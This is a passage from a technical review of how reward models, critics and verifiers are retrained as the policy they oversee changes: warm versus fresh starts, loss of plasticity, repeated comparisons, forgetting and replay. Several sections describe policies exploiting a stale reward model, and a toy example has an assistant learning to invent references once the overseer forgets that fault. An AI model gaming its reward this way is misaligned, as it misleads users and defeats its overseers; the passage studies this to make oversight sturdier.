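where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. A token earns a positive reward if the reward model finds it more likely than the reference does. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and PRIME trains that score to predict whether the final answer is correct. As soon as a checker has graded a batch of the policy's answers, the same batch can update the reward model.

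The policy, the reward model and the reference all start from the same weights, so $\pi_\phi$ initially equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logarithm is zero, and every token gets a reward of zero. The overseer scores all answers equally at first and learns to distinguish them only during the run, so PRIME needs no separate stage of reward model training. Cui and colleagues start the reward model from a supervised fine-tuned model, and report that even the base model works.

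The PRIME paper also reports that updating the reward model online, on the current policy's answers, is key to the method's success, and argues that a static reward model eventually leads to overoptimisation. Its headline results don't isolate the benefit of these updates, because they compare PRIME with training on final outcomes alone, which uses no token-level rewards. In that comparison, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and improved performance by 6.9%.

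According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps only training prompts for which the policy produced both correct and incorrect answers. The overseer, a reward model, trains on the same filtered batch, so it gets no new examples from prompts that the policy always solves or always fails.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a way to update a critic for the many tasks that have no checker, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 acts as the critic and compares its own answers in pairs, using written rubrics. It first learned to judge from a mixture of preference datasets during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot continually updates the critic on K2's latest answers to problems with checkable results, such as mathematics and coding.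 The developers expect the improved judgement to carry over to work that no program can grade. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a research report as an example of such work.

Each update to the critic is a warm start from its previous weights. The new labels cover only work that can be checked, such as proofs and programs. If K2's essays become more polished and more misleading during training, the critic has to recognise the change from what it learned on that checkable work, because none of the new labels are about essays. *Kimi K2* does not compare this method with a frozen critic, so how well this learning transfers to essays is unknown.

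### Critiques that change with the mistakes

A critique model's feedback can become less useful as the agent it critiques improves, even if the feedback remains accurate. Advice to read the task before clicking may help an agent that has just begun training, but it is useless once the agent's remaining errors are subtle. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a method called ECHO to keep critiques relevant as the agent's policy changes. They trained agents on four kinds of task: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching (DeepSearch).

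In ECHO, the policy first attempts a task and an external reward model gives the attempt a score $s_o$. The critique model writes eight separate critiques, the policy tries again once with each, and the reward model scores each new attempt $s_r$. A critique earns

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1$$

A critique that raises an attempt's score from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a reward of about 0.05, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 gets 0.29. Finding the last small fault in a good attempt therefore brings more reward than improving a bad one by the same amount. GRPO then updates both models on the same batch.

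The critiques became more specific as the agent improved. Li and colleagues classified them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that general advice fell from 62% of critiques early in WebShop training to 9% late in training, while critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The critiques also remained useful. Early in training, a second attempt gained 5.7 points more reward with a critique than without one, and late in training the difference was 7.3 points.

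To measure the effect of updating, Li and colleagues froze the critique model and left everything else unchanged. With Qwen3-4B as both policy and critique model, the scores were:

| | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique model | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Frozen critique model | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Updated critique model | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

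On SciWorld, the smaller policy scored more than 10 points lower with a frozen critique model than with no critique model. A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, also scored lower with frozen critiques (72.19, against 81.24 without them). On ALFWorld, the smaller policy did slightly worse with frozen critiques, but the larger one did better.

Staleness may not explain all of this gap. Li and colleagues describe no critique training before the run, so the frozen model was apparently an ordinary language model that had not been trained to write critiques. The updated model was both more current and better trained. The training curves give some separate evidence of staleness, because on WebShop the run with frozen critiques did well early and slowed later. A cleaner test would co-train the critique model for half the run and then freeze it.

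ECHO took 11% to 25% more time than training without critiques, mostly because the second attempts involve longer texts. Its critique model and policy also learn from the same fixed external reward model. If that reward model gives high scores to the wrong behaviour, the critique model learns to recommend that behaviour and the policy learns to do it, even if the critique model stays up to date with the policy.

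### A verifier that inherits from the policy

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a proof verifier and training a proof generator. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. To make the first verifier, they took a model already fine-tuned on mathematical and coding reasoning and used reinforcement learning to train it to match human experts' scores. They started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs that the verifier would score higher.

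From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the previous verifier's skill at verifying proofs with the previous policy's skill at writing them. Shao and colleagues made this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which generally means sampling many outputs, discarding those that fail a quality test and training on the rest.

The paper does not specify which model the rejection fine-tuning started from, so it is unclear whether this counts as a warm start. If it started from the latest generator or verifier, the new verifier inherited that model's weights. If it started from the original base model, the earlier models influenced the new verifier only through their proofs and critiques, which would have served as training examples. A flaw in the old verifier could carry over in either case.

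In the last two iterations, an automated process built on the verifier's own analyses replaced human labels, which adds another way for old errors to carry over. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, so the procedure as a whole clearly works for proofs. But Shao and colleagues report no other starting point for the verifier, so the score can't show whether this one was better than returning to the base model.

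### Slowing the policy down

Instead of updating the overseer more often, a developer can limit how far the policy moves between updates. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, did this with Agent PRM, a method that scores each action an agent takes. In each round, the current policy attempts many tasks, a new reward model $Q_i$ learns to predict from those attempts how well each action will turn out, and the policy trains on the new scores:

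$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big)$$

where $s$ is the history of the task so far and $a$ the next action. The usual KL penalty keeps the policy near its original weights. Here the reference is the previous round's policy $\pi_{i-1}$, whose attempts supplied the reward model's training data, so the penalty holds the policy where the reward model should be accurate.

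A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows how much protection this can guarantee. Let $e$ be the overseer's error on an output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{i-1}}[e] + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1})}$$

If the policy moves by 0.02 nats, the average error can rise by at most 0.1. If it moves by 2 nats, the bound allows a rise of 1, so it guarantees nothing. Wolf and colleagues saw policies move by hundreds of nats over whole answers. The overseer may well stay accurate beyond the guaranteed range, but a developer would have to check that with new labels.

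Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 10,000 attempts per round. Success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the reward model. Retraining the reward model allowed further progress. The published algorithm specifies the data and loss for each new reward model but not its starting weights.

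Keeping the policy close did not always prevent overoptimisation. In one run with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the reward on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury had controlled for the policy's drift in this experiment and was investigating whether the reward model had too little training data. Comparing several reward models trained on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores kept rising. The reference also moves each round, so the penalty limits how far the policy drifts in one round but not over many. A long project therefore also needs a fixed reference.

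The Game24 experiment restrained the policy while also updating the critic. The policy's learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value over the run, and policy training paused whenever the critic's ranking got worse, until the critic caught up. Developers have more reason to restrain the policy when labels arrive slowly, because a fast checker would let them keep refitting the overseer as the policy changes.

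### Updated or frozen, warm or fresh

The clearest comparisons in these studies are between an updated overseer and a frozen one. In Cooper, ECHO and the Game24 experiment, the updated overseer had newer labels, more training and different weights, any of which could have contributed to its advantage. A developer choosing between a warm and a fresh start has already decided to use the new labels and needs to know whether the old weights help or hurt. Comparing against a frozen overseer doesn't show this.

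A researcher could adapt Cooper to find out by stopping the co-trained run at step 120 and saving the policy, the reward model and all the pairs collected so far (up to about 61,000, at 512 problems a step). They would then train a second reward model from the original mathematics model on the initial 58,700 answers and the saved pairs, with the same total number of updates as the first. They would continue the policy from the same checkpoint twice, once with each reward model, and keep updating both reward models. The two reward models would have learned from the same data in a different order, and the second would never have had the weights that the policy had been training against.

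## Warm starts and the loss of ability to learn

Researchers have compared warm and fresh starts on the same data for image classifiers and game-playing agents, which gives some evidence on whether old weights help or hurt. They have found two problems. A warm-started network may fit the new data well but do worse than a freshly started one on examples it has not seen. It may also become slower to fit new data, which is what *loss of plasticity* usually means.

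The two problems need different tests. Poor generalisation shows up as lower accuracy on held-out examples at equal training accuracy, and slow learning as a smaller fall in training loss over the same number of updates.

### Same data, different starting weights

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split a dataset's training images into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it converged, then on all the images. For comparison, they trained a second network from random weights on all the images. The task did not change between the first network's two stages of training because both halves came from the same dataset.

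They used three kinds of model: ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network), a three-layer perceptron (a simpler neural network) and logistic regression. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. With the Adam optimiser, the accuracies (%) on held-out images were:

| Model | Start | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
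|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fresh | 78.0 | 93.6 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Warm | 74.4 | 93.5 | 35.0 |
| Perceptron | Fresh | 39.4 | 76.7 | 11.6 |
| Perceptron | Warm | 36.1 | 69.4 | 9.9 |
| Logistic regression | Fresh | 33.8 | 22.4 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | Warm | 33.3 | 22.2 | 9.9 |

The warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as the fresh ones did but generalised worse. Logistic regression hardly suffered, as expected for a model with a convex loss. A developer who builds an overseer by freezing the language model and training only a linear scoring head with the Bradley-Terry loss is also doing logistic regression, on the difference between two answers' features. The head's starting weights should then make little difference if training runs to convergence.

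A warm start lowered final accuracy even when the earlier network had trained on half the images for only a few epochs (passes through the data). When Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images and retrained on all the images so far after each batch, warm starts trained much faster than fresh starts but fell further behind in accuracy as the data grew.

They also looked for training settings that would remove the problem. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size let warm-started networks match fresh ones, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. Those networks' final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so training had in effect erased the warm start. Three standard forms of regularisation helped, but warm-started networks still performed worse than fresh ones.

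### Shrinking the old weights

The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, *shrink and perturb*, is a compromise between the two starts. Before each new round, the training code multiplies every weight by a factor below 1 and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_i^{t} = \lambda\,\theta_i^{t-1} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.30, and adding noise of 0.01 brings it to 0.31. Setting $\lambda = 1$ without noise gives an ordinary warm start, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the random noise. In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, training with $\lambda = 0.6$ matched the accuracy of fresh starts and was much faster.

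Ash and Adams suggest that shrinking the weights works by balancing the gradients from old and new examples. A warm-started network already fits the old examples, so their gradients are small and the new examples dominate training. Shrinking makes the network less confident while mostly preserving which class it ranks highest. This raises the loss on the old examples, so they influence training again. Shrinking only the last layer was not enough.

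Shrinking an overseer's weights towards zero would also weaken what the language model learned in pretraining. A more natural version would shrink them towards the base model:

$$\phi_k^{\text{start}} = \phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\phi_{k-1} - \phi_{\text{base}}) + p$$

This resembles the blended start that Wolf and colleagues tried for policies. It is only a suggestion, since Ash and Adams did not test this version or any reward models.

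Their results are also hard to transfer to overseers because a fresh start in their main experiments meant random weights, whereas an overseer's fresh start already has pretrained weights. They did test a closer case by training a ResNet on one dataset and then on varying fractions of another. Starting from the first network often helped when the second dataset was small, but random weights often did better as it grew. The crossover point depended on the data and was hard to predict. Preference datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so a developer has good reason to keep the pretrained weights. These experiments don't show whether keeping the weights from earlier preference training also helps.

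### Why a network might stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, or worse than one at some learning rates.

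Another experiment by Dohare and colleagues is closer to the case of an overseer trained on cumulative data. A network began with five classes of CIFAR-100 images and received five more at each stage, always training on all the images so far. At each stage it was compared with a network retrained from scratch on the same images. The warm-started network did better for the first 40 classes but then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. By then it had trained for 20 stages of 200 epochs each, far more than an overseer usually gets. Old weights can therefore help for several rounds before they start to hurt, and a comparison that stops early may favour the warm start.

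Researchers have proposed several causes, one of which is inactive units. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, no gradient passes through the unit, and its incoming weights stop changing. In one of Dohare's experiments on handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units had become inactive after 800 tasks.

Growing weights are another possible cause. Large weights tend to make the loss very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so training with a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress along the flat ones. The units' outputs can also become redundant, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features to build on. Dohare and colleagues measure this as a fall in *effective rank*.

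In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) argue that no earlier explanation fits every case. They attribute loss of plasticity to a loss of curvature, meaning that the loss surface bends in fewer independent directions as training goes on. In their experiments on three image datasets, plasticity fell when these directions disappeared, and the regularisers that protected plasticity also preserved the directions.

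Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that monitoring one of these quantities to decide when to reset the overseer can fail. They construct a network with a nearly full effective rank that gradient descent can't improve at all on a particular task, although a sufficiently wide random network would almost solve the task in one step. The rank depends only on the inputs, so it can't show that the features are useless for predicting the labels. The example is artificial, but it gives a reason to measure learning directly.

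### Resetting value critics

Reinforcement learning has the longest record of deliberate resets. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that heavy training on early data can do an agent lasting damage. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further data points.

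In a separate test, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the data were good enough and that the old agent's weights had kept it from making use of them. This is a small-scale example of the case for retraining from scratch on cumulative data.

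To fix this, they periodically reinitialised some or all of the layers and kept the stored data. In all three algorithms they tested, this included at least part of the value critic. In SPR, an algorithm for Atari games, they reset the last layer of the value network. In SAC, which controls simulated robots, they reset the whole policy and the whole critic. In DrQ, which controls them from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers in both the policy and the critic. When they tried resetting the parts of DrQ separately, the critic mattered most in most tasks, but resetting all the parts was the most reliable. Average scores (leaving out the top and bottom quarters) rose from 501 to 656 with SAC and from 569 to 762 with DrQ.

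Whether resets helped depended on how heavily the agent reused its data. At one update per step, SAC scored 401 with resets and 500 without, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. At 32 updates per step, it scored 651 with resets and 301 without. Keeping the data was also essential. When Nikishin and colleagues deleted DrQ's stored data at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

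Dohare and colleagues studied PPO, which stores much less data. With standard PPO, a simulated ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. They attribute the decline to both forgetting and loss of plasticity. Their method, *continual backpropagation*, reinitialises a few of the least-used units at a time. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps. The policy and the value critic were separate networks, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of reinitialising units in the critic. Dohare and colleagues warn that a full reset is impractical with so little stored data, since the agent would lose everything it had learned.

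These results apply more directly to value critics than to reward models. The critics in SAC and DrQ learn partly from their own predictions of later rewards, so an early error can feed back into their training targets. An early error in a reward model doesn't change its human labels, but it can affect which answers the policy generates next and therefore which answers people label.

### Language models lose plasticity slowly

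Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on images or robot control. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained and tested eight GPT-style text models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into numbers).

The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese remained new to the main model. They reset the optimiser before each language, which rules out its stale internal state as the cause of any loss of ability to learn.

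Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 5-million and 12-million-parameter models got worse immediately after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh. Larger models benefited from the other languages first. The largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by more than 1.5% before it began to rise. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the point at which decline begins as

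$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ counts language tasks of 5 billion tokens and $P$ counts parameters outside the embedding layer. A model ten times as large can train about 6.7 times as long before it starts to lose plasticity. Greater size delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are long extrapolations, since the largest model used to derive the formula had 314 million parameters. But they agree with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that 1-billion-parameter models became worse starting points for fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models at that length.

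Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The researchers looked for a cause inside the networks but found none that applied in every case. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of one layer's units had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

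Preference training is very short by comparison. If the 7-billion-parameter reward model in the earlier cost estimate kept its weights through all 50 rounds of cumulative data, it would process about 5.1 billion tokens. That is roughly as many as in one language task in the June 2026 study, and less than a thousandth of the amount at which the formula predicts a decline. Dohare and colleagues likewise expect methods that protect plasticity to help little when a large pretrained model is fine-tuned on a few tasks.

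The token count is only a rough guide, because reward models learn from a different loss and see the same text repeatedly. It also doesn't measure harm to generalisation, which Ash and Adams caused with a few epochs of training. And if a base model lost plasticity during its long pretraining, a fresh start restores the overseer's plasticity only to the base model's level.

Short training can improve later learning. Schulz (*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, November 2026) trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a simple button game for 64 updates. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. That copy then learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those whose rewards were unrelated to their answers, so the difference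 came mostly from the benefit of informative rewards, not damage from uninformative ones. An ordinary evaluation before the new task would not necessarily have revealed the advantage. Schulz trained models to act, not to judge, but the result is a reason not to assume that every extra round of training makes a network harder to teach.

No published study seems to have measured loss of plasticity in reward models for language models. A developer could adapt the Vietnamese test by holding some comparisons out of every round. After each round, they would train a copy of the overseer on part of this set, measure the loss on the rest, and discard the copy. Running the same test from the base model would show what loss a fresh start could reach.

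An experienced overseer may begin with a lower loss than a new one and have less room to improve. To account for this, Wang and colleagues divide the reduction in loss by the initial loss. On that measure, a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 are both gains of 25%. The developer should still check the final held-out loss, since an overseer that learns slowly may be the better judge if it started with a much lower loss.

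### Training on the same comparisons again

For reward models, memorisation is a more immediate concern than loss of plasticity. Suppose a reward model warm-starts through five rounds and makes one pass over the cumulative data each time. It trains on the first round's comparisons five times, the second round's four times and the fifth round's once. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, the oldest make up a third of its training and the newest a fifteenth. A model trained from scratch in round five repeats comparisons only if it makes several passes, and then it repeats them all equally.

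Repeated passes over the same comparisons give the model more chances to learn the labellers' mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the strength of the training signal is one minus the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. It is 0.5 when two answers have equal scores, 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. An old comparison therefore barely affects further training once the model has memorised it, but a wrong label keeps producing a strong signal until the model has memorised it as well.

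At the extreme, a reward model can memorise so much in one pass through the data that its performance collapses on the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a milder version in OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Changing the learning rate had fairly little effect, but training for more than one pass quickly led to overfitting and clearly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. The problem persists in larger models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer training for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and got the best results from a single pass.

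*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for stopping early. Its simplified setting has a fixed set of possible answers, each with its own score, and all the scores start equal. After one gradient step with step size $\alpha$, the difference between two answers' scores is

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\,\big[(n_+(a) - n_-(a)) - (n_+(a') - n_-(a'))\big]$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count an answer's wins and losses. An answer with 60 wins and 40 losses gets a score of $20\alpha$ above the starting level, and an answer with one win and no losses gets only $\alpha$. The small step treats the single win as weak evidence. If training continued to convergence, the undefeated answer's score would keep growing, because nothing in the data limits it. The theorem assumes that the scores start equal, and a warm start breaks this assumption. One careful pass in each round can therefore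 add up to the long training that the developer wanted to avoid.

Other results are less worrying. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why reward models favour long answers, the researchers usually stopped training after one or two passes, when accuracy on held-out comparisons had levelled off. For one analysis they continued to five passes, and accuracy did not fall significantly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes that one pass is common but several recent projects got strong results with two or more. Wolf and colleagues made five passes in every round, and their policies still improved.

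Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. OpenAI reported a worse held-out loss, while *A Long Way to Go* reported stable accuracy. A model can show both. If it scores the worse response in a held-out pair 1 point higher, the loss on that pair is 1.31. If further training widens that gap to 4 points, the loss rises to 4.02 but accuracy stays the same. Policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage.

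Repeated exposure is easier to control than the starting weights. A developer can keep the warm start and limit how often each old comparison appears, for example by training on a small sample of them each round. Too small a sample risks forgetting. Retraining from scratch on all the comparisons avoids repeating some more than others, but takes more computation per round than training on a sample. In either case, the developer should count each comparison's passes over the overseer's whole history, since a setting of one epoch per round doesn't show the total.

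## Forgetting earlier failures

When a network trains on new data, it can get worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This differs from loss of plasticity, because a network that forgets may still learn new data well. Forgetting is especially harmful in an overseer, because once it stops penalising an old fault, the policy can return to that fault. The risk is greater if the policy restarts each round from its original weights, since the original policy may already have the fault. Similarly, if a deployed monitor forgets how to detect an old attack, users can use that attack again.

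### A fault that comes back

Suppose an assistant invents references. A toy reward model scores its answers on two features, whether an answer gives specific details ($d$) and whether the details are invented ($i$):

$$r = w_d\, d + w_i\, i$$

A vague answer scores 0, one with real details scores $w_d$, and one with invented details scores $w_d + w_i$. Both weights start at zero. Each round, the company starts from the reward model's previous weights, trains it on only the latest comparisons, and stops when the preferred answer leads by 2 points.

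In round one, labellers prefer vague answers to answers with invented details. The rejected answers have both features, so training lowers each feature's weight to -1. Answers with invented details now score -2, and the policy learns to be vague.

In round two, labellers see vague answers alongside a few with genuine details, and they prefer the detailed ones. Training raises $w_d$ from -1 to 2 but leaves $w_i$ at -1, because none of the answers contain invented details. Invented details now score 1, more than a vague answer. The policy therefore gives genuine details when it knows them and invents details when it doesn't.

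In round three, the labellers therefore see invented references again. Training on their comparisons brings the score for these references back down to -2, but also cuts the score for genuine details from 2 to 0.5.

| Reward model | $w_d$ | $w_i$ | Genuine details | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | -1 | -1 | -1 | -2 |
| After round two | 2 | -1 | 2 | 1 |
| After round three | 0.5 | -2.5 | 0.5 | -2 |
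| Fitted to rounds one and two together | 2 | -4 | 2 | -2 |

One set of weights satisfies all the labels, so the labellers did not contradict themselves. The fault came back because round one had taught the reward model a crude rule against details, and round two removed that rule without replacing it with a better one. Retraining from scratch on round two's data alone would have been worse, because the reward model would have given invented and genuine details 2 points each.

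A test set drawn only from round two would not reveal the problem, because it would contain no invented references. To detect it, the company would have to keep held-out comparisons from every round. In this toy model the swings soon shrink, and a fourth round on genuine details would leave inventions at -0.5. Real networks have many more faults to track but also many more features for telling them apart. Wolf and colleagues gained little from mixing in old comparisons when they kept the total number fixed, so such cycles may be less common than the example suggests.

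### Forgetting in preference training

The closest evidence on forgotten preferences comes from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference objective and then on another, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. As in PRIME, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under a reference model.

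The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Bhandari and colleagues always measured both against the original model, so the untrained model counts as 50% accurate. The table shows results on the first objective before and after training on the second.

| Dataset | Order of training | Margin | Accuracy (%) |
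|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
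| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

Forgetting was partial and uneven. On HH-RLHF, the policy lost about a quarter of its harmlessness margin in one training order and more than two thirds of its helpfulness margin in the other. On UltraFeedback, where the two objectives reward similar answers, the second stage of training improved performance on the first objective. An average margin can also hide losses. In one PKU-SafeRLHF run, the helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 10 points, which can happen when large gains on some pairs outweigh losses on many others.

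These are rewards implicit in a policy, and a separate reward model with its own scoring head might forget more or less. The second stage also introduced a new objective, whereas an overseer's later rounds usually apply the same standard to new answers. Those later rounds are more like the UltraFeedback runs, though the invented references show that consistent labels can still interfere with each other.

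Every second stage continued from the first stage's weights, so the study can't separate the effect of training order from that of the data. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects for policies in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They collected the successful answers that a policy produced during reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned two copies of the original policy on them for one pass each, with the same training settings. One copy received the answers in the order the policy had produced them, and the other received them shuffled.

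The researchers then measured how far each copy's final success rate on each problem fell below the best rate it had reached. The copy trained in order lost more in all six combinations of model and task. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, it lost 12.4 percentage points and the shuffled copy lost 4.3. Order alone can therefore cause forgetting, at least in models that learn to write answers. But the ordered copies also peaked higher in all six cases, and in two of them they finished with the higher success rate. Training in order resembles warm-starting an overseer on each round's new data, while shuffling resembles a fresh start on cumulative data.

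### Replaying old comparisons

The most direct remedy is to mix old comparisons into each new batch. When Shen and colleagues added an equal-sized batch of earlier successes at every step of the ordered training, the drop from each problem's peak shrank in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. This doubled the number of examples per step, and in three cases the final success rate was slightly lower.

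Replay has also preserved a network's ability to predict reward, which is closer to an overseer's job. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tested agents that learned several tasks in sequence. The researchers had expected the part of each agent's network that predicted reward to forget selectively. With replay, this part separated successful steps from unrewarded ones on an old task about as well at the end of training as it had just after learning the task (99%, 106% and 101% of the earlier level in three runs). Without replay, later training completely overwrote the network's internal representations.

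Replay protects only what the stored data cover. If 20 of 4,000 old comparisons concern invented references and the company replays a random 400 each round, it will replay about two of those 20, which may be too few. Sampling evenly across known faults would help. Shen and colleagues did something similar when they chose a problem at random and then one of its stored answers, which kept common problems from crowding out rare ones.

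A company that has had to delete its old labels could try substitute data. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of continued pretraining, used a different text corpus because the model's original data were unavailable. This reduced forgetting substantially, but loss on held-out text became a less reliable guide to how much the model's task performance had dropped.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

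A developer can also use old comparisons to restrict how the overseer learns from new ones. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on new comparisons and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on old ones. A small training step of size $\alpha$ changes the old loss by about $-\alpha\, g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$. If that dot product is negative, learning the new data makes the old loss worse. *Orthogonal gradient descent* then subtracts the conflicting part:

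$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

In round two of the toy example, the new gradient points along $(-1, 0)$ and the old one along $(1, 1)$. Their dot product is -1, and the projected gradient is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Each step raises $w_d$ and lowers $w_i$ by the same amount, so the score for invented details stays at -2. Training ends with $w_d = 2$ and $w_i = -4$, the same weights that fit both rounds together.

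*HPSv3++* (2026) applies this method to a reward model for generated images. The original model had learned from images made by older generators, and the researchers wanted it to judge images from a newer one as well. They trained it on 191,466 new comparisons and used 285,000 old ones only to compute $g_{\text{ref}}$. Accuracy on the old benchmark fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. It rose from 67.2% to 74.7% on the new benchmark for visual quality, and from 67.4% to 79.8% on the new benchmark for following the prompt.

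A loss of 1.1 points is small, but the researchers report no run without the projection, so ordinary fine-tuning might have lost little more. The final model scored 86.7% on the old benchmark, but only after another stage of training with other changes. The developer also still has to keep old data, because every step with the projection needs an extra forward and backward pass on old comparisons, much as replay does.

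Projection can only help where the gradients of the old and new objectives conflict. Bhandari and colleagues compared these gradients during the second stage and found them almost perpendicular, with average cosines between -0.007 and 0.028. At a cosine of -0.007, projection would remove less than 1% of the step's length. The policy still forgot, probably through indirect changes that projection is not designed to catch. Their measurements covered only a few steps and the small set of weights they trained, so larger conflicts could have occurred elsewhere.

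### Adding weights instead of changing them

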